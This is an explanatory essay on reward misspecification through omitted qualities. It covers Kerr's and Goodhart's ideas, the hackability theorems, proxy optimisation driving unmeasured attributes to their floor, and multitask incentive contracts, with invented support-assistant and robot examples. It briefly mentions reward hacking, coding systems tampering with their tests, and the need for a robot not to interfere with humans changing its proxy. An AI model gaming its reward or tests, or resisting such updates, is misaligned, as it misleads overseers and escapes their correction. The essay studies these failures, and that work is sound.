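# Reward misspecification through omitted qualities, and how the gap is detected

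## What it means for a reward to leave a quality out

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the score that developers use to train or select an AI system and the results that people want from that system. Omission is one form of this mismatch, in which the score depends on some of the qualities people care about but not others. An employer who pays typists by the page but wants accurate pages has the same problem. Management scholars wrote about it decades before anyone trained a language model.

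Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system acts, a program scores what it did with a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring actions more likely. The system's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which for a chatbot means choosing words. Optimisation is any search through policies that tends to move towards higher reward, whether or not it finds the best one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in this loose sense. A company that writes twenty versions of its chatbot's instructions and keeps the one with the best score is also optimising, even if it never trains anything.

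A company might put a language model in charge of customer support and reward it for tickets closed per dollar. A ticket is the record of one customer's problem, and it counts as closed when the model marks it resolved. Customers like their tickets closed quickly, but they also want lasting solutions, correct information and a courteous tone, and the score includes none of these three qualities. The true objective is everything customers care about in the model's work, whether or not anyone has written it down. Tickets closed per dollar is the proxy reward, the measurable score that stands in for that objective.

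The proxy reward and the true objective can favor different versions of the assistant, as these invented figures show. For ten dollars, a hasty version closes 120 tickets, and 72 of those problems stay solved. A careful version closes 100 tickets for the same money, and 90 stay solved. The reward is tickets closed per dollar, so the hasty version scores 12 and the careful one 10. The company therefore keeps the hasty version and gets a fifth fewer lasting fixes for its money. The quality gap is this loss on the true objective, which the proxy reward does not measure.

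Rewards for language models are usually more elaborate than a ticket count, but they also reduce an objective with many parts to one number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes three common sources of that number: a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, another AI system that acts as judge, and a program that checks a final answer or runs tests on code. With any of them, very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can earn the same score. The survey defines misspecification as any failure of the proxy to preserve the true objective's ranking. Any omission meets that definition. For example, if two replies differ only in courtesy, the ticket count scores them equally even though customers prefer the more courteous one.

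### Kerr and Goodhart

The best-known statement of the problem is Steven Kerr's 1975 management article. In his updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) observes that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, often to the near exclusion of the rest. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications. Among the causes he lists are managers' fascination with simple "objective" standards and their attention to whatever is easy to see; publications are easier to show than teaching. The observation predates Kerr. Martin summarises a 1956 article by V. F. Ridgway that describes a case very similar to the support assistant, in which a public employment service judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, and they placed few applicants in jobs.

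Goodhart's law also dates from 1975, when the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This differs from Kerr's idea, though people often treat the two as one. In Goodhart's case, closed tickets were linked to contented customers until the pressure to close tickets broke the link. Kerr's case needs no such link, because the employer never rewarded the behaviour he was hoping for. Omission is closer to Kerr's case, since the ticket count can stay accurate while the service gets worse.

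Boettger and Greer (1994) dispute that this is folly in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argue that organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can then be sensible. A company might deliberately leave courtesy out of the score because it trusts the model to be polite anyway or dislikes every available measure of politeness. The definition of an omitted quality should therefore not depend on anyone's intentions or mistakes.

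### The definition, and three errors that resemble it

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) represents the quality of a piece of work as a list of numbers, q₁ to q_N, one for each quality dimension. The true objective is then a weighted sum, w₁q₁ + … + w_Nq_N, with every weight positive, though the sum is a convenience and the real objective need not be one. Quality i is omitted if it has a weight in the true objective but changing q_i alone never changes the proxy reward. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses the term "subset proxy" for a score that depends on only some of the features that matter.

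A reward can omit courtesy even if the score changes when an assistant becomes politer, because the test for omission holds everything else fixed. Courteous replies tend to be longer, and a model's words cost money, so a politer assistant may well close fewer tickets per dollar. In that case, the higher cost lowers the score.

Whether the reward leaves out lasting solutions or discourages them can depend on how the company counts tickets. If a customer who comes back with the same problem counts as a new ticket, each failed repair gives the assistant another ticket to close, and the score can rise as lasting solutions become rarer. The company would then be rewarding the opposite of what its customers want, which is worse than leaving it out. The reward only omits lasting solutions if the company counts each customer's problem once, at the first closing.

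A reward can also count a quality but give it too little weight. Suppose the company adds courtesy to the score, at a quarter of the weight customers would give it. Wang and Huang assume that a fraction λ of the system's behaviour follows the evaluation and the rest follows the true objective. A quality with true weight w and reward weight r then has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, and a quality outside the evaluation has only (1 − λ)w. If λ is 0.8 and each quality has a true weight of 1, courtesy has an effective weight of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.4, while the lasting solution, which the score omits, has 0.2. The company gets that 0.2 without rewarding it. Kerr had noticed that some employees likewise care about doing the job well whatever the incentives, in which case the employer is "only a fortunate bystander".

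Nobody has measured λ for a support assistant, and the figures above are only an illustration. Whatever the true values are, an underweighted quality is still part of the score. A manager who breaks the total into its parts can see courtesy fall and raise its weight, but the breakdown won't show that fall if the score omits courtesy.

Measuring a quality badly is different from leaving it out. In Kerr's example, an insurance company's claims division tried to reward accuracy in paying surgical claims, which it measured by returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who were underpaid wrote angry letters, but those who were overpaid mostly kept quiet. New staff soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" The reward system included accuracy, but its measure detected only underpayments. Neth's version is a proxy based on a feature that nobody values in itself, chosen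 because it seems to go along with one that people do value.

The fourth error arises with rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria for scoring an answer. A verifier, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward, where all criteria describe desirable properties, as the total weight of the criteria that the verifier passes divided by the total weight of all criteria. Suppose a rubric for replies about refunds gives weight 5 to stating both the deadline and the right form, 3 to a working link, and 2 to a greeting by name. A reply has the link, the greeting and the deadline, but does not mention the form. A strict verifier gives it (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. A lax verifier mistakenly passes the half-met criterion and gives it 1.0, even though the criterion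 and its weight are sound. Whether the refund arrives affects neither score because no criterion covers it, and even a flawless verifier would not fix that omission.

Mahmoud and colleagues separate verifier failure from what they call rubric-design limitations by changing one thing at a time. They first keep the rubric and the answers fixed and replace the training verifier with three stronger judges. If all three reject a criterion that the training verifier passed, that is verifier failure. They then compare strong judges that use the rubric with strong judges that rate the answer as a whole, without a list of criteria. Disagreement between these suggests rubric-design limitations, but it can't show whether the rubric omits a quality, since a rubric that includes every quality but weights them badly could produce the same disagreement.

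Industrial psychologists drew up a similar list for the standards by which firms judge employees. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching note from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, adapts the list from a 1950 article by Brogden and Taylor. "Criterion deficiency" means leaving out a relevant element, and "criterion distortion" means combining elements with the wrong weights. The list also includes "contamination", where something extraneous gets into the standard, and bias from unequal units of scale, which are both kinds of bad measurement. It has no separate entry for a verifier that wrongly passes a criterion. The note's closest example is a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions more generously after learning that the employee did well on a test.

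The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. If the company starts to check whether a customer writes again within a day, one could say that it measures lasting solutions badly, or that it measures the first day well and omits the rest of the month. The choice depends on how finely one divides quality into dimensions, not on any fact about the assistant. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ: more weight, a better instrument, a stricter verifier or a new criterion. It also affects how failures are counted. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, lists under-investment in unmeasured qualities as a separate mechanism from gaming tests and manipulating the environment in which a program runs, and warns against pooling them into one rate of "reward hacking". For example, the rate at which a coding system tampers with its tests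 does not show how often it writes code that nobody can maintain.

### A robot and three rooms

Optimising a reward that omits a quality does not always lead to bad behaviour. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the proxy reward counts only some of the rooms.

A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if they rank two policies in the set in strictly opposite orders: J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) < J_true(π′), where J is a policy's expected total reward. A tie under either reward does not count. The hasty and careful support assistants are such a pair if the proxy reward is tickets per dollar and the true reward is lasting repairs. A robot that can either clean or skip each of three rooms has eight possible policies.

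| Rooms the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy that counts the attic | Proxy that counts attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With the attic as the only room that counts, cleaning it alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would much rather have the two rooms. That is a reversal. With two rooms in the count there is none. Policies that score 0 on that proxy have a true reward of 0 or 1, those that score 1 have 1 or 2, and those that score 2 have 2 or 3. The ranges touch and never cross. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that leaving out details is harmless so long as all of them together matter less than any single one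 that stays in. (In this example equal importance is still safe.)

The robot example also shows the effect of wrong weights when the proxy omits nothing. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points and the proxy counts all three equally, no reversal occurs. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the proxy reverses the ranking of the kitchen alone and the other two rooms together. The attic and bedroom are worth 2.5 points in total, less than the kitchen, but they score 2 on the proxy and the kitchen scores 1.

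Even where no reversal is possible, the owner can end up with a worse result than the robot could have delivered. A robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom but never enters the kitchen gets the top proxy score of 2, and the dirty kitchen leaves a quality gap of one point. Training on this proxy cannot make the house worse by the owner's standards, but it does not reward the robot for cleaning the kitchen.

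This limited safety is lost once the robot can act probabilistically. Suppose the proxy still counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen. One robot cleans only the attic, 90% of the time, so its expected proxy score and true reward are both 0.9. Another cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, each 80% of the time, so its expected proxy score is 0.8 and its true reward is 1.6. The first robot scores higher on the proxy but earns only slightly more than half the second robot's true reward.

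When cleaning was all or nothing, the smallest possible gain on the proxy was one room, and the kitchen, which the proxy omits, could at most cancel it. With probabilities, the gain on the proxy can be arbitrarily small (0.1 here), while the kitchen can still change the true reward by much more. In general, if one robot cleans the attic with probability p and the other cleans the bedroom and kitchen with probability q, the order reverses whenever q is between p/2 and p. This can also happen with robots that don't rarely clean. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen scores 2 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that skips the attic 5% of the time and always cleans the other two rooms scores 1.95 on the proxy and 2.95 on the true reward.

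Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are the normal case. If a set of policies leaves room for small changes in every direction, a proxy that never reverses the true order must rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. This follows because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy does each thing. Each reward therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of those frequencies, and unless two rewards share the same direction, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Moving from the bedroom-and-kitchen robot to the attic robot, for example, raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.7. Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because both sets still leave room for such changes.

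Under the original theorem, any finite list of policies has some proxy that differs from the true ranking without reversing it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition: the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. If the robot's only choice is how often to clean the whole house, any reward either rises with that frequency, falls with it or stays flat, so a proxy that isn't flat must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it.

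A language model samples each word from a set of probabilities, and training shifts them a little at a time. The support assistant is therefore much more like the robot that acts by chance than like the one with eight options.

This is less worrying than the theorem alone suggests. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" because it counts any reversal, including those between policies that training would never reach. They give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would get low proxy reward and high true reward without endangering anybody. A hackable reward may never lead to harm, and when Pan and colleagues trained systems on nine hand-made proxies, hacking appeared in five.

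Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), instead define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the system's behaviour before training or typical human behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Suppose that training on the two-room proxy produces a robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen, for a true reward of 2. If the untrained robot cleaned each room half the time, it earned 1.5, so the trained robot's behaviour is not hacking. If the untrained robot cleaned each room 80% of the time, it earned 2.4, so the same trained behaviour is hacking.

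Laidlaw's threshold is too lenient for finding omitted qualities. A support assistant could lose all its courtesy and still pass if it became fast enough to improve overall. The definition of Skalse and colleagues is too strict, since almost every reward for a system that acts by chance fails it. The more useful test here is the narrower one of whether the score changes when one quality changes and the others stay constant.

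## When optimising what is measured lowers what is not

In the household robot example, the robot could clean the attic without cleaning the kitchen any less. Suppose instead that its battery lasts for only two rooms a day, and that it has so far cleaned the kitchen and the attic. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, training will move the robot from the kitchen to the bedroom. The owner loses nothing if she values the kitchen and the bedroom equally, but she loses a good deal if she cares most about the kitchen.

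Leaving a quality out of the reward does harm when it draws on the same limited resource as the measured qualities, optimisation goes far enough to shift that resource away from it, and the omitted quality is worth more than whatever replaces it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out these conditions in a general model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

### The model

The model represents the state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, or quality dimension, that a human cares about. The true objective is a continuous function U that rises with every attribute. The human can describe only J of the attributes to a robot, where J is smaller than L, so the proxy reward depends only on those. The rest, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call "unmentioned", are the omitted qualities. The robot then changes the world gradually, and its proxy reward approaches the highest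 value that the world allows.

The attributes compete because of a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state and C rises with every attribute. One can read C as the resources a state uses minus the resources available. Once a state uses all the available resources, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

If the state converges to a final point, every attribute the proxy does not mention is at its floor there (Theorem 1). This holds for any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it mentions. Suppose the robot stopped while an unmentioned attribute was still above its floor. It could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on a mentioned one. This would raise the proxy reward, which does not depend on the unmentioned attribute, so the robot had not reached the highest proxy reward.

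The proof never uses the true objective, so Theorem 1 alone cannot show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal".

### A budget of 100

Suppose the support assistant has 100 units of computing to spend. It spends m units on closing tickets, which the company measures, and q units on checking that repairs last, which nobody measures. The proxy reward is m. The true value of the work is √m + √q. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the tenth unit of checking helps less than the first. The assistant starts at m = 20. The last column of the table gives the value under a different true objective, ln m + ln q.

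| m (the proxy reward) | q | √m + √q | ln m + ln q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | falls without limit |

With square roots, the value rises from 13.4 to 14.1 at the even split, falls back to 13.4 when m reaches 80, and ends at 10. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a company that looks only at its score sees steady progress as m goes from 20 to 100 and can't tell when its customers start to become worse off.

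Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain such turning points by an attribute's *sensitivity*, the value added by a little more of it divided by the resources used. At the start, one more unit for tickets adds about 0.11 to the value, and taking that unit from checking removes only 0.06. At m = 50 both figures are 0.07. At m = 80 the unit adds only 0.06 through tickets and removes 0.11 through checking, so every further unit moved to tickets lowers the total value.

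Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true objective is the sum of all four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. (With two attributes, this is the square-root budget in different units.) The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, optimising the proxy brings those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time the true objective rose at first and later fell below its starting level.

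### How large the loss can be

The square roots suit a quality that people can do without. Under them, the value can't fall below 10 however long the assistant optimises, because customers who lose all the checking still have their closed tickets. If nothing can make up for the complete absence of the quality, the logarithms are suitable, because they set no lower limit. Each halving of q lowers the value by the same 0.7, and q can always halve again.

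Theorem 2 gives the conditions for unlimited losses. It uses a condition called compactness, which holds if, for every level u, the set of states that are within the budget and have a true value of at least u is closed and bounded. Roughly, a robot that keeps moving the world in any one direction must eventually exceed the budget or push the true value below u. If compactness holds, then for any level u, any incomplete proxy and any unmentioned attribute, there is a threshold for that attribute's floor below which full optimisation ends with a true value of u or less. Conversely, if compactness fails, some incomplete proxy has a path to its highest reward along which the true value keeps returning to a fixed level.

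The logarithmic budget meets the condition when both attributes are measured on a logarithmic scale, with x = ln m and y = ln q, so that the value is x + y. Neither x nor y can exceed ln 100, about 4.6, so if their sum is at least u, neither can be below u − 4.6. The set is therefore bounded. If u is the starting value of 7.4, the threshold for q is 20, since any lower floor lets the assistant go past m = 80. With a floor of 1, the final value falls to 4.6, and with a floor of 0.01, it falls to zero.

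The proof of the first direction again moves a small amount of resources. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy reward among the feasible states worth at least u. If the floor leaves room to shift a little from that state's unmentioned attribute to a mentioned one, the result is a feasible state with a higher proxy reward than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that keeps raising its proxy reward towards the maximum eventually exceeds the proxy reward of every state worth at least u, and it can't return to one without lowering its proxy reward. In the example, m = 80 has the highest proxy reward of the splits worth at least 7.4, and m = 81 has a higher proxy reward but is worth less.

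### When qualities improve together

Both proofs rely on the robot giving up some of an unmentioned attribute to get more of a mentioned one. Many qualities don't trade off in this way. For example, an assistant that finds the cause of a fault before it replies may both close the ticket sooner and produce a repair that lasts. Wang and Huang allow for cases where effort on an evaluated quality can also raise an unevaluated one, which they call free-riding. They argue that free-riding reduces the neglect of unevaluated qualities but does not end it, as long as some unevaluated quality is imperfectly correlated with all the evaluated ones.

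Wang and Huang correctly predict that the assistant will spend too little on checking, but this neglect does not always leave customers worse off than before the optimisation. Suppose that every unit spent on tickets also does the work of a quarter of a unit of checking. With square roots, the value rises from 13.7 to 15.0 when the whole budget goes to tickets. The best split would put 76 units into tickets and yield 15.3, so the assistant does neglect checking, but customers are still better off than before. If each unit spent on tickets does the work of only a tenth of a unit of checking, the value falls from 13.5 to 13.2, and customers are slightly worse off.

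Theorem 1 assumes competition all the way down to the floor, so it doesn't apply to this version of the budget. When m is 100, the remaining checking is a by-product of the work on tickets, and cutting it would free none of the budget.

### Stopping short of the limit

The theorems also describe only the end point of optimisation. Neth points out that they give no rate of convergence, and that deriving one requires further assumptions about the path. In the budget example, a company gains from training if it stops anywhere between m = 20 and m = 80.

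In practice, developers stop early, and many also subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the system moves away from the starting model. Suppose the assistant maximises m − (m − 20)²/60. It then stops at m = 50, which is the best possible result. If the company divides by 120 instead of 60, the assistant stops at 80 and the whole gain is lost. If it divides by 160 or more, the assistant reaches 100 despite the penalty. To choose a suitable penalty, the company would need to know how the value depends on q, which it does not measure.

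*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that if a reward model's expected error on its test data is low enough, optimising the learned reward will not produce a bad policy. For any fixed level of error, however, there are realistic sets of data on which the reward model looks accurate and still leads to a bad policy, because training moves the policy towards behaviour that the data seldom covered. Similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

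How training changes a policy also matters. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models on a reward. In the simplest version of their model, the pressure on an answer is its current probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. An answer that the starting model almost never gives therefore gains probability very slowly, even if the proxy wrongly gives it a high reward. They prove that training on a flawed reward stays close to training on the true one for a given length of time if the errors affect only sufficiently improbable answers. Those answers must be rarer for the result to hold over longer training. An assistant that has never closed a ticket without reading it may not learn to do so in a short training run, even if doing so would score well.

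Shang and colleagues also found that some reward errors help training. Suppose the average reward is 0.5, an excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, and a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.6 and a probability of 50%. The pressure towards each answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the excellent answer and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the mediocre one, ten times as much. Training can then stay near the mediocre answer for a very long time. A proxy that gives the mediocre answer a low reward avoids this. So a reward that gives no credit for partly correct work leaves out something users value, yet it can lead to fully correct work sooner. Their proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, but they also report experiments with language models that support the general point.

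In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the outcome depends on how capable the agent is. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A companion theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", covers constrained agents. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that lets a sufficiently constrained agent improve on present performance. A measure that is useful for a weak optimiser can therefore be dangerous for a strong one, much as the number of tickets closed is a good target between m = 20 and m = 50.

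Even very strong optimisation need not end badly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimisation as keeping only the cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. Without a Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum, while in the "strong" case the goal falls to its minimum. The square-root example is a strong case if every split uses the whole budget, because the value approaches 10, the lowest any split can give, as the threshold approaches 100. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the result depends on the gap between the proxy and the goal. Top scores still tend to indicate good results if very large gaps are rare compared with very large values of the goal. If such gaps are common, top scores come mostly from the gap, and further selection becomes useless or harmful.

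Another way to stop short is to build a system that does not maximise. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, recommend research on quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of its possible actions. If the assistant picks from the half of all splits with the highest m, the average value is 13.3, almost the same as at the start. With the top tenth it is 11.9, and with the top hundredth 10.6. This limits the damage without measuring q, but someone still has to choose the fraction.

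### How much the missing quality matters

Suppose the value is √m + a√q, where a is the importance of checking relative to tickets. Full optimisation gives a value of 10 whatever a is, because no checking is left. The starting value is 4.5 + 8.9a, so full optimisation leaves the company worse off only if a is greater than about 0.62. If a is 0.5, the value rises from 8.9 to 10, though the best split would have given 11.2.

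Under logarithms, a small weight offers less protection, because for any positive a, ln m + a ln q falls without limit as q approaches zero. But with a = 0.1, the value stays above its starting level until q is below about 0.00001 of a unit, so a realistic floor on q would prevent the harm. The risk therefore depends on how low the value is when q is at its floor, and a weight estimated from ordinary cases may be a poor guide to that.

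Neth uses this point to argue that compactness, the condition in Theorem 2, is too weak in one respect, because it implies harm only if some floor is low enough. In his example the true value is x + y, the proxy is x, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither attribute below zero. Optimising the proxy leads to a true value of about 4.25. Compactness holds wherever one starts, but this result is a loss from x = y = 3, where the value is 6, and a gain from x = y = 2, where it is 4.

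In another respect, he finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every true objective with a lowest possible value. One can transform x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. Compactness then fails, though the proxy still leads to the same bad state.

He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state that is best by the true objective, some unmentioned attribute is above its floor. By Theorem 1, optimising the proxy then can't end at the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy then ends in a worse state than the start. The square-root budget satisfies both conditions from m = 20, since the starting value is 13.4 and no split without checking has a value above 10. If the assistant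 instead starts with m = 4, q = 16 and the other 80 units unused, the starting value is only 6. Minimal Balance still holds, but Actual Balance does not, and full optimisation raises the value to 10.

Actual Balance is the better condition for judging when omission causes harm. It concerns the present state and the effect of losing one quality entirely, and people may be able to judge both without writing down a complete true objective. Neth also suggests a measure of the stakes. The loss compared with the best state is 14.1 − 10 = 4.1, so it would be worth giving up as much as 4.1 units of value to find out the true objective and optimise that instead. The loss compared with the start is 3.4.

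These calculations assume a system that follows only its proxy. The outcome is less extreme when only part of the behaviour follows the evaluation, a share that Wang and Huang call λ. If λ is again 0.8, checking keeps an effective weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for tickets. With square roots, the assistant then puts about 96 units into tickets and 4 into checking, for a value of 11.8, which is better than 10 but still below the starting value.

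Adding the missing quality to the reward may not be enough either. Cross and colleagues studied proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates from the true objective. They consider states in which no attribute can be raised without lowering another. They prove that if the range of possible states is bounded and any of these states has a true value of η or less, optimising some such proxy will push the true value to η or below in the limit. In the budget example, every full use of the 100 units is such a state, including m = 100. The proxy 2m + q rewards checking, but each unit adds more to the score when it goes to tickets, so the assistant ends with no checking and a true value of 10. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent trained on both meals served and customer satisfaction, where some such proxy is highest when satisfaction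 is zero. They stress that they show only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to limit the robot's impact, so that it keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value while it optimises the others. If the proxy and the true objective assign the same value to the mentioned attributes under those conditions, any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true value. An assistant that starts with m = 10, q = 80 and 10 units unused can then raise m to 20, which increases the value from 12.1 to 13.4. It can't reach the even split, because that would require reducing q. This remedy is difficult to apply because the robot must hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed for it. Existing methods try to do this by restricting changes to the world in general,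 and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to do reliably.

The other remedy is to update the proxy as the robot works. At regular intervals the human checks the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. This does not protect against the worst possible robot, which could destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy before the human checked. The safest policy against such a robot is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers unmentioned attributes only to raise mentioned ones.

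If the robot is efficient, the human should reward the J attributes with the highest current sensitivities. Close enough to the current state, every gain on that proxy is also a gain in true value, because each swap moves resources from attributes that matter less at the margin to attributes that matter more. At m = 20 the company should reward tickets, and as m approaches 50 it should stop. The robot must also be slow compared with the human. If the company checks again after the assistant has moved 40 units, m is 60 and the value is 14.1, so the delay has done little harm. If it checks only after 70 units, m is 90 and the value is 12.6, which is below the starting value. The robot must also not interfere with the human's ability to change the proxy.

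Combining the two remedies guarantees that the state converges to the one that is best for the human, which neither remedy guarantees alone. This holds if each further increase in an attribute adds less to the true objective and uses up more of what the constraint allows. At each step, the human rewards only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others constant. The combination also requires everything that each remedy requires separately.

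Neth objects that the combined remedy requires even more. Different attributes enter the proxy at different times, so the human must be able to measure each of them, and nobody can calculate sensitivities without some measure of true value. People use proxies because they lack such measurements. The budget example supports this objection. It has only two attributes, so the most and least sensitive ones are m and q, and the remedy amounts to rewarding the true objective.

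He considers a less demanding procedure, "chill optimization". The company builds the best proxy it can, optimises it, stops when things start to get worse, and then looks for a better one. This may not reach the best state, or even improve on the start, since an assistant that begins at m = 60 makes things worse from its first step. But the procedure doesn't require sensitivities or a measure of how good things are, only someone who can tell that they are getting worse while the score is still going up.

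## Rewards for output and rewards for low cost

The support assistant is scored on tickets closed per dollar, which rewards both output and low cost. The score rises if the assistant closes more tickets for the same money, or the same tickets for less. Both rewards can lower a quality that the score omits. Rewarding output draws effort away from that quality, while rewarding low cost can remove it directly, because the company may save money by no longer paying for it. Economists modelled these two effects separately in the 1990s.

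### Two tasks and one supply of effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why so many employees get a fixed wage even where the employer could measure output and pay for it. One example is the dispute over bonuses for teachers whose students test well. Supporters expected the bonuses to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing and drill the basic skills that the tests cover.

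In the model, an employee puts effort t₁ into a task that the employer can measure and t₂ into one that it can't. The work is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the employer and costs the employee C(t₁, t₂). The employer sees only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ², and pays a wage of αx + β. The bonus rate is α and the fixed part is β. An uncertain income is a burden to an employee with risk aversion r, so the total gain to both sides is

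B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ².

The employee, however, maximises αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂). This means adding effort to the measured task until one more unit costs α, and to the unmeasured task only until one more unit costs anything at all. That amount need not be zero, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will do some without a bonus. If the employee does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is

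α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

The subscripts denote rates of change. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes further effort on the other more costly. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the employee drops for each unit of effort added to the measured task. The numerator is therefore the value gained minus the value lost, and the denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy.

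Suppose that B₁, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are all 1 and that the employer measures output perfectly, so σ² is 0. If the tasks don't compete, C₁₂ is 0 and the best bonus rate is 1. If C₁₂ is 0.5 and the unmeasured task is just as valuable, the best rate is 0.5. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much, the best rate is zero, even though output is measured perfectly. If it is worth three times as much, the best rate is −0.5, so the employer fines the worker for output. If the tasks instead make each other easier, the best rate rises above 1. For example, it is 1.5 when C₁₂ is −0.5 and the tasks are equally valuable.

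The result is starker if the employee minds only the total effort, not how it is divided between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Any bonus for finishing on time then leads the builder to put all their effort into speed. They prove that if the job is worthless without some effort on the unmeasured qualities, the best contract of this form is a fixed wage, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

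A fixed wage can also be better than a bonus under milder assumptions. Suppose a human support worker spends m hours a day closing tickets and q hours checking repairs, and the day's work is worth 20√m + 20√q dollars. The worker is content to work eight hours, and working m + q hours costs 5(m + q − 8)² dollars in tiredness or boredom. On a fixed wage, the worker does eight hours and divides them as the employer asks. Four hours on each task produces $80 of value. With a bonus for time spent on tickets, the worker stops checking repairs. The best bonus, about $3.50 an hour, adds about twenty minutes to the day, and the work is worth $57 after subtracting the cost of the extra time. The bonus is better only if the weight on checking falls from 20 to below about 3.

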